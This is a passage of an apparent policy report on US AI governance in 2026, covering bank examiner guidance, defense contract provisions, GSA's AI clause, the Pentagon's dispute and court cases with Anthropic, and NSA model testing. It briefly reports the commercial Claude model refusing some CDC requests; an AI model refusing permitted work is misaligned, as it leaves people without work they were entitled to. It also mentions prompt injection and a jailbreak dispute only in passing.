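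Senator Elizabeth Warren and the OCC also disagree about what examiners should be able to do with banks' answers. Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she warned the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of AI-enabled risks. The OCC says the changes focus examiners on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness and legal compliance, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. The OCC also says it may take action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank.

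The senator's argument is strongest for problems that look minor until they cause a loss. A missing record of who can shut an agent down usually does no harm, but it could lead to a large loss during an attack. Under the November rule on unsafe or unsound practices, examiners can act before a loss, but they have to connect the missing record to a threat of material financial harm. That connection is easier to show for an agent that moves millions of dollars than for one that answers questions about branch hours.

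On the other hand, examiners who could criticize any gap in paperwork might push banks back into the routines that made the old model guidance unpopular. Neither side has much public evidence, because examination findings are confidential.

### Can a guide with no legal force set practice?

The OCC says its AI framework sets no expectations for banks and that it doesn't expect them to use the framework to assess themselves. It attached a similar disclaimer to its 2023 cybersecurity program for examiners, according to ICBA's *OCC Releases Cybersecurity Supervision Work Program* (2023). But the 2023 program followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a bank could prepare for both at once. The AI framework has its own six headings, so a bank that organized its AI policy around NIST's four functions may now have to match its records to a second list.

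Within two weeks, lawyers were treating the AI framework as a preparation guide. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli advised banks to document what their AI tools are allowed to do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. He also urged banks to review vendor contracts and incident plans, especially for agents that can change account records or execute transactions. Law firms benefit from such caution, but a bank that expects these questions would be unwise to ignore the advice.

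The law firm Lowenstein made a similar prediction in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) about another voluntary document, a version of NIST's AI framework that has 230 control objectives and is adapted for financial firms. Lowenstein expects such frameworks to become "examination scaffolding". Examiners would ask where the bank has put each control in place, who owns it and what evidence shows that it works. If that happens, NIST's ideas will reach banks through the financial industry's version, even while NIST's own revision is late.

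Some bank compliance staff may already treat voluntary texts much like rules. Compliance Alliance, a company owned by 30 state bankers' associations, offers its members a form to complete before they adopt an AI system. The form, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Pre-Implementation Assessment*, lists NIST's AI RMF, which no bank has to follow, and a Treasury report under the heading "Rule".

Examiners' questions may also change how a bank runs its systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, but banks were largely unaffected. The OCC (2024) partly credited years of pressure from supervisors to improve banks' technology. That explanation is plausible, although the agency was praising its own work and banks had other reasons to invest in reliable systems.

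SR 11-7 had more force than the new framework because examiners then had more freedom to criticize a bank for departing from guidance. The OCC's current rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, bars examiners from criticizing a bank solely for departing from guidance, but lets them refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct.

Suppose an examiner finds that nobody can quickly stop the refund agent. If the numbers support it, she can write that the agent could lose a material sum before anyone intervenes and describe how a bank might control it, but she can't write that the bank has violated the framework. She therefore has the most leverage over agents that belong in the highest risk tiers, and can do little more than ask questions about a tool that drafts internal memos.

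The framework will probably affect what records banks keep more than how strict their controls are. At many banks, examiners will ask for an inventory, a named owner and a list of what each agent may do, which a bank can produce without much argument. Each bank still decides how many wrong refunds are too many and how long an agent may run unwatched. Banks' suppliers can expect many more requests for documents, but few common standards for how well an agent has to perform.

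## Which AI rules do the Defense Department and other federal buyers pass on to contractors?

Federal buyers can write AI requirements into contracts, while bank examiners can mostly just ask questions about AI. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to put AI security requirements in its contracts, but almost a year later the department has apparently not published the terms. It has pushed much harder for a term that has suppliers give up their own limits on how the military uses their models.

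### Principles the department wrote for itself

In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. The department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023, is more specific. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review certain ones before development and again before the military fields them.

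Both texts bind the department, not its suppliers, but some of their content reached companies. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that buys commercial technology, turned the principles into worksheets for its project teams and vendors, with questions such as how to roll back a system that goes wrong. The principles therefore became part of some projects, but not a standard contract clause.

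At least one contract, OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the department, cites the weapons directive. According to excerpts OpenAI published, the agreement bars the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the policies as they stood at the time, so a looser directive later wouldn't change it. If OpenAI is right, this is another case of a contract keeping an old text in effect.

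The department doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn either text, but its leaders' attitude has changed. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy whose "responsible AI" section is subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The strategy required an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Unlike the 2020 principles, this requirement was meant for contracts from the start.

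### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The defense authorization law for fiscal 2026, which took effect on December 18, 2025, has several provisions on AI. One of them, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gives the Defense Department 180 days to write a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address threats such as model tampering, model theft and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. It must also cover testing, auditing and staff training, and provide for the use of "industry-recognized frameworks", which could include NIST's.

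Section 1512 imposes no duties on contractors. It also required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on the department's AI security practices, including any use of unauthorized or foreign AI, and on how well its policies match industry frameworks. By early December there was no public sign of the policy or the report, though the department may have sent the report to Congress without releasing it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes guidance that took effect on September 8, but software development is a much narrower subject than Congress set.

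*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires, then make contractors follow those practices by amending the DFARS or taking similar action. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. As far as feasible, it should draw on NIST's 800-series publications and extend existing programs such as CMMC.

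According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, a third provision, section 1533, called for an AI model oversight team by June 2026 and a department-wide framework for assessing models by June 2027, with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. The law firm notes that Congress didn't ask for a list of prohibited uses, which the Biden administration's framework for national security AI had included.

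| Provision | Who it covers | What it requires | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | The department | Security policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31 | No public sign of either |
| Section 1513 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a defense contract | Security framework, then contract duties | No public framework; progress update was due June 16 |
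| Section 1532 | The department and its contractors | No DeepSeek or other AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver | Enacted |
| Section 1533 | The department, and indirectly the companies whose models it assesses | Oversight team by June 2026; assessment framework by June 2027 | No public sign of the team; framework not yet due |

Congress had not enacted the fiscal 2027 defense bill by early December, so these provisions still stood as written.

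### What section 1513 could mean for a supplier

Section 1513 covers a company that sells the Army software for spotting vehicles in drone video, because the company develops and deploys AI under a contract with the department. If the company adapted another developer's model and runs the software on rented cloud servers, the law doesn't directly cover that developer or the cloud provider unless they have such contracts of their own. To cover them, the department would have to add a flow-down term, as it did for engineering drawings. Section 1513 doesn't cover a contractor that only uses a chatbot to write its own invoices.

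The drone company's duties would depend on what it does, because Congress told the department to tailor the rules to each task. Storing a model might carry different duties from training one. Congress also wanted the strictest rules for the most capable systems, with protection similar to that of national security systems.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) predicts that these terms may help establish de facto standards outside the national security sector. CMMC's history gives some reason for doubt, because contractors could put defense work on a separate network and leave the rest of the business unchanged. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are harder to separate. If a developer sells the same model to the Army and to the public, a thief who copies the weights from a commercial server has also stolen the Army's model, so the developer would have to protect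 every copy. By Bradford's reasoning, rules on protecting weights could spread further than rules on protecting drawings, unless the developer trains a separate model for the government.

None of this will happen soon. Crowell & Moring notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract duties. CMMC took almost six years to go from a defense bill into contracts, and at that pace the AI terms would arrive in late 2031. The department also has no working inspection system to extend, because CMMC's outside assessments are suspended. NIST's security controls for AI are still drafts.

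Section 1513 also gives the department a reason to limit the duties, because it requires the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. The department made a similar argument when it suspended the second phase of CMMC.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, that would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals of $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. These companies would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that the information they had given the department was still accurate.

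A developer couldn't easily meet those duties by monitoring only its defense work, because to certify who can reach a model's weights, it would have to know who has access on every team that handles them. The bill might therefore change practice at a handful of large developers fairly quickly, but it wouldn't cover the drone company unless the company's contract was very large. In October it was a separate bill, though senators often try to attach such proposals to the annual defense law.

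### What civilian agencies ask for

Civilian agencies take their instructions on AI from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 appear to remain in force. Under M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, an agency must test a system and assess its likely effects before letting it influence something like a benefits decision. The agency must then monitor the system and make sure people can step in. Under M-25-22, which covers purchasing, agencies must keep vendors from training models on nonpublic government data without permission. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems. In December 2025 OMB added guidance on President Trump's order against "woke AI", under which agencies may buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

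These memoranda affect companies mainly through contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other agencies buy from, has written three versions of its AI terms in 2026. It published the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It narrowed the clause in June after strong objections from industry, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains.

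The final version became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued it as a *class deviation*, a change to purchasing policy that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Rulemaking will follow, but GSA hasn't announced dates. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its main standing contracts on November 6.

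| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any purchase of AI capabilities | A language model processes government data | The government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of American models | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors needn't pass them down for fully open models |
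| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles", with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma | The same principles without that example | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four kinds of provider | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
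| Shutdown costs if the agency ends the contract for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25 percent of the order |

In its March draft, GSA asked for documentation consistent with NIST's AI RMF, and in the June draft it based its four kinds of provider on the framework. The final version drops those four definitions but uses NIST's catalog of security controls to define open-source components. GSA seems to have found NIST's texts useful for definitions, but it wrote the duties itself.

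One of those duties requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails or makes its output more biased or less truthful. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot, and the new version is more willing to give medical dosages without a warning. If the change is material, the contractor should tell the agency. A developer can't report such a change unless it compares the new version with the old one.

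The clause sets no minimum safety standard for the model. The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend the model at any time. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that nobody knows what "ideological" means in the clause and that officials could use the word against companies whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, also sees some room for political pressure, but less than in the drafts. Their concern is reasonable, because suppliers can't test for "ideological" content if the government hasn't defined it.

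Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that private companies copy the clause's combination of advance notice, early access to a replacement model and tests run by the buyer. A single blog post is weak evidence that the clause is spreading, and Zava warns that private buyers shouldn't assume they have GSA's bargaining power. But the clause would make sense outside government, because a hospital that depends on a model has the same practical problem as an agency when the supplier replaces it.

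GSA's clause doesn't cover every federal purchase, and it regulates only what agencies buy. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal purchasing rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. The FAR Council, which writes government-wide purchasing rules, could issue one.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department's "any lawful use" term led to a public conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

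The policy was only a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy through the software or directly see how the department used the model.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage limit and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

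Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. For instance, an agency could keep a promise to obey the law and still buy millions of people's location records, then have a model assemble a profile of each person.

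The department objected mainly to a supplier being able to rule out a lawful military operation, since in its view elected and appointed officials answer for those operations. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term.

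Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal work. Alternatively, the department might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

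Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that defense contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The department then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. It also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

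People usually associate the label with spying or sabotage. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels but chose a rarely used statute. Amodei had offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the designations rested on different statutes. A federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and to the wider bans. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

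On August 27 the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after it had already taken two of the three actions. The government had conceded that Anthropic had no back door into models running on the department's systems, and that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

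The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had become increasingly hostile in the press to protect the integrity of its models. The court found this hard to believe, partly because the department had kept negotiating after the ban and had told Anthropic "we are very close here". The government was also discussing how it might use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

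But on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth hadn't exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

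The judges' questions in May had pointed in that direction. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label. By contrast, the San Francisco court reasoned that if every advanced model is a black box, unpredictability can't explain why the government singled out Anthropic.

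The courts also differed on how much to defer to the department. When the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during an active military conflict. The San Francisco court accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but said that deference didn't allow the government to punish critics.

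The government has the better argument on its choice of supplier, and even the San Francisco court said the department was free to pick another vendor. Its case for the broader punishment is much weaker, because a buyer that simply dislikes a supplier's terms can decline to buy, and the evidence that officials feared sabotage was thin. However, the appeals court's ruling suggests the 2018 law may not require much evidence of that kind.

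On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

For now, the department can exclude Anthropic from purchases covered by the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. The August ruling went against the wider bans on other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers in the San Francisco case said defense contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a tool for writing defense software. But those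 statements concerned the section 3252 designation and the related directives, so a contractor can't be sure that the same limits apply to the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

That uncertainty could extend the label's effect beyond its legal terms. A contractor with both military and commercial customers might use Claude for one group and a different model for the other, but it would have to prove that the two never mixed, so dropping Claude entirely could be cheaper and safer.

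### Can a buyer spread the removal of a limit?

The department has had some success among its suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", as Vincent reports. This doesn't prove that all eight made concessions, since some may never have had limits that conflicted with the term, and OpenAI's published excerpts show that a company can accept broad lawful use and still write some restrictions into the agreement.

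GSA's March draft would have extended the idea to civilian government. It gave agencies a license to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) linked this license to the Anthropic dispute. The draft also barred the AI from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies, though it didn't require the supplier to retrain the model.

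According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June and limited the license to the purposes of each contract. Accounts of the final clause don't mention the return of either the ban or the broader license. The final clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, but that power is much narrower than a right to every lawful use. The Defense Department's term therefore hasn't become the civilian default, at least in GSA's contracts.

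An added control also spreads to other customers more easily than a removed limit. A developer that builds a better test for one buyer can run it for everyone at little extra cost, but waiving a usage rule for one buyer leaves the rule in place for the others. For this reason, Anthropic's looser military policy existed alongside a stricter commercial one.

Limits that a developer trains into a model are harder to remove for just one customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve this. A developer may need a separate government model, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, to avoid such refusals. A separate model is expensive, but it leaves the public version unchanged.

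The removal of limits is more likely to spread through competition between suppliers. A company that keeps a limit can lose a contract to one that doesn't, and after February 2026 it also risks a public designation. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A smaller developer might drop a limit before negotiations begin, without any court hearing about it.

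One supplier's refusal also does little to protect the public if the department has eight others. Anthropic's limits could stop the department from using Claude for mass surveillance, but not from using another company's model. Only Congress or the department itself could set a limit that applied to every supplier.

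## How far do the intelligence agencies' AI rules and model tests reach?

The intelligence agencies have published principles for their own use of AI and plenty of security advice. But the AI rules that matter most to companies are now secret, unlike the Defense Department's clauses, which contractors can read before signing. Since June 2026, the director of the NSA has been responsible for deciding, using a classified test, which new commercial models are good enough at hacking to warrant a government preview. Few developers build models that powerful, but many American companies use them.

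### Rules for the agencies' own use

In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, published six principles of AI ethics. They cover respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity and fairness, human judgment, security, and sound science. A longer framework listed questions for staff who buy, build or use AI. For example, if an agency used software to find suspicious ships in satellite images, staff would ask who is accountable for a wrong identification and which version of the software made it.

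The office called the framework a guide, not a checklist, and neither text binds suppliers. NIST's AI RMF later covered many of the same topics, but this doesn't prove that NIST borrowed from them, because many organizations were writing similar lists at the time.

Stricter rules accompanied President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25). The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) banned agencies outright from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's immigration classification. It also required agencies to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

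Other uses, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone so that soldiers or police could act, counted as "high-impact". Before using AI this way, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It also had to seek an independent evaluation where feasible. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement for up to a year at a time, but the agency had to publish the number of waivers every year.

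One of these duties could have changed what suppliers do. If an agency couldn't see the data behind a commercial model, it had to get a description of the data from the supplier, including its source and quality. The supplier could then have given much the same document to a bank with little extra work. But agencies had until April 2025 to start, and President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, so the practice had little more than a year to become routine.

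The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) repeals and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the companion framework officials wrote to carry out NSM-25. The administration justified the change in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) by saying the old memorandum "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

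NSPM-11 prohibits censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The 2024 list prohibited some specific uses, so officials had to avoid them without first debating whether they were legal.

The AI provisions in recent intelligence authorization laws still apply because a president can't rescind a statute. They assign duties to agencies, not companies. A law enacted in December 2022 set out responsibilities for agencies' AI officials. Two years later, Congress required the NSA to have an AI Security Center, and in December 2025 it ordered the center to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft.

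| Text | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles and framework | Intelligence agencies | No public sign of withdrawal, though agencies must bring their policies into line with NSPM-11 |
| 2024 memorandum and framework | National security agencies | Rescinded June 5, 2026 |
| AI provisions in intelligence authorization laws | Intelligence agencies | In force |
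| NSPM-11 | National security agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | In force |

### What the new memorandum asks of suppliers

NSPM-11 may affect companies more than the text it replaced did, because it requires agencies to use their contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

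Developers often replace a model with a new version. Under such a contract, a supplier would have to keep the old version running for its national security customers until officials approved the new one. It could run a separate copy on a classified network, so its other customers would probably not notice any difference.

The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. The requirement covers subcontractors, and exceptions can last no more than a year. A large contractor choosing an AI supplier therefore has to consider the supplier's relations with the government as well as its product, which is a practical concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

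Much of the detail was still to come. Officials were supposed to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems by September 3, and to draft baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods by October 3. There was no clear public sign of any of these by early December, though some may be classified.

NSPM-11 directs officials to keep the governance policy as consistent as they appropriately can with rules for other federal systems, such as the OMB memorandum on civilian agencies' use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires national security systems to meet cybersecurity requirements at least equal to those for other federal systems. So on paper, civilian rules are spreading to the intelligence agencies more clearly than the agencies' rules are spreading elsewhere.

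### Security advice that anyone can read

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023, and the center publishes most of its advice jointly with other agencies. In April 2024, it worked with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain to issue guidance on running AI systems built by other companies. It followed with guidance on protecting AI data in May 2025, and in December 2025 it contributed to advice on using AI in industrial control systems, such as those in power plants.

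The advice is fairly concrete. Some public image collections used to train models are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy a lapsed address and put a different picture there, which a company then downloads as training data. To prevent this, the list's compiler can record a digital fingerprint of each original image, and the company can reject any file that doesn't match.

The NSA wrote the 2024 guidance mainly for national security systems and defense contractors, but recommended it to anyone bringing AI into a managed environment. Several governments have signed it, so a multinational can use the same text in each of those countries. That makes the guidance easy to adopt, but there is little evidence of how many companies have done so. The guidance is voluntary, so companies that follow it don't receive a certificate or report their compliance to anyone.

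The October 2026 incident practices, which the NSA wrote with CISA and NIST's testing center, have the same limitation. This guidance will probably spread further if a contract or an insurer's application form refers to it, as happened with older security measures.

### Who decides which models to test

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the preview program. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, puts security agencies and the Treasury in charge and gives NIST a small role.

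| Task | Who does it | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests and set the threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, is consulted |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting White House officials, CISA and others in the Defense Department | None named |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted, as above |
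| Share the assessments | The agencies that build the tests, with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | None named |

The threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was no good at breaking into computers, wouldn't meet it. Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This first outside release may come well before the public one.

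The Treasury, NSA and CISA must also form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute patches.

The order doesn't name CAISI, NIST's testing center at the time. By contrast, the 2024 memorandum made the center (then the AI Safety Institute) the government's main contact for developers that volunteered their models for testing, while the NSA ran classified tests of cyber capabilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), CAISI still had agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the new assessments might build on its work. Both programs cover cyber risks, but the order doesn't change biological and chemical testing.

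CAISI may also have been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports of this instruction, which he noted came soon after the order (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). If the reports are right, companies can no longer learn much even from the civilian tests.

Developers that want to prepare for the NSA's new threshold have no criteria they can read, unlike the companies whose commercial products the NSA graded under the Orange Book.

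The 2026 order leaves NIST in charge of civilian security standards, as Congress chose in 1987, but it gives the NSA director the decision on products intended mainly for civilians. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House went further in October by choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

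### From a voluntary program to export controls

Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the executive order. The company had described the model in April as a major advance in hacking ability. A draft from May would have given the government 90 days with each model. The signed version cut this to 30 days and added the Commerce Department to the consultations, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

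A week after the signing, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Three days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the grounds were concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible *jailbreak*, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards.

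Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, although the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic probably did this because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and an AI company can't easily check every user's nationality.

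Anthropic replied that other available models could already do what worried officials, and that security staff did it routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. If they were right, withdrawing one model took a useful tool from defenders and did little to stop attackers.

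The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. None of these terms came from a published rule.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

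The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on August 1, and officials planned to discuss it with companies three days later, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They didn't publish it. On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework and learn which companies are participating and what legal authority is behind it, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

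The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). It also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but later declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Is this a licensing system?

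The order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics on both left and right think the government created one anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the order establishes a "de facto involuntary" approval regime and cites the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

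Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues against that reading on the grounds that the order invokes no statute that would allow a permit system, and that courts would quickly stop one without plausible statutory backing. That seems right about the order, but the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under export controls, a separate power that the disclaimer doesn't limit. The government can therefore run a voluntary program and still have a way to punish a company that releases a model against its wishes.

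Courts also rule only on what somebody challenges. OpenAI got its approval in 12 days, much faster than it could have won a lawsuit, and it will need the government's goodwill for its next model.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because the company changed its plans at the government's request and then waited for permission. In some ways the company was worse off than an ordinary license applicant, who can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. But there is little evidence of a lasting system. Both episodes took place within about four weeks, before the framework was finished, and the framework could have made later reviews either more predictable or more demanding.

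The Center for American Progress concedes that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to an administration holding this power without public rules, since officials could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's for political reasons.

### Why keep the tests secret?

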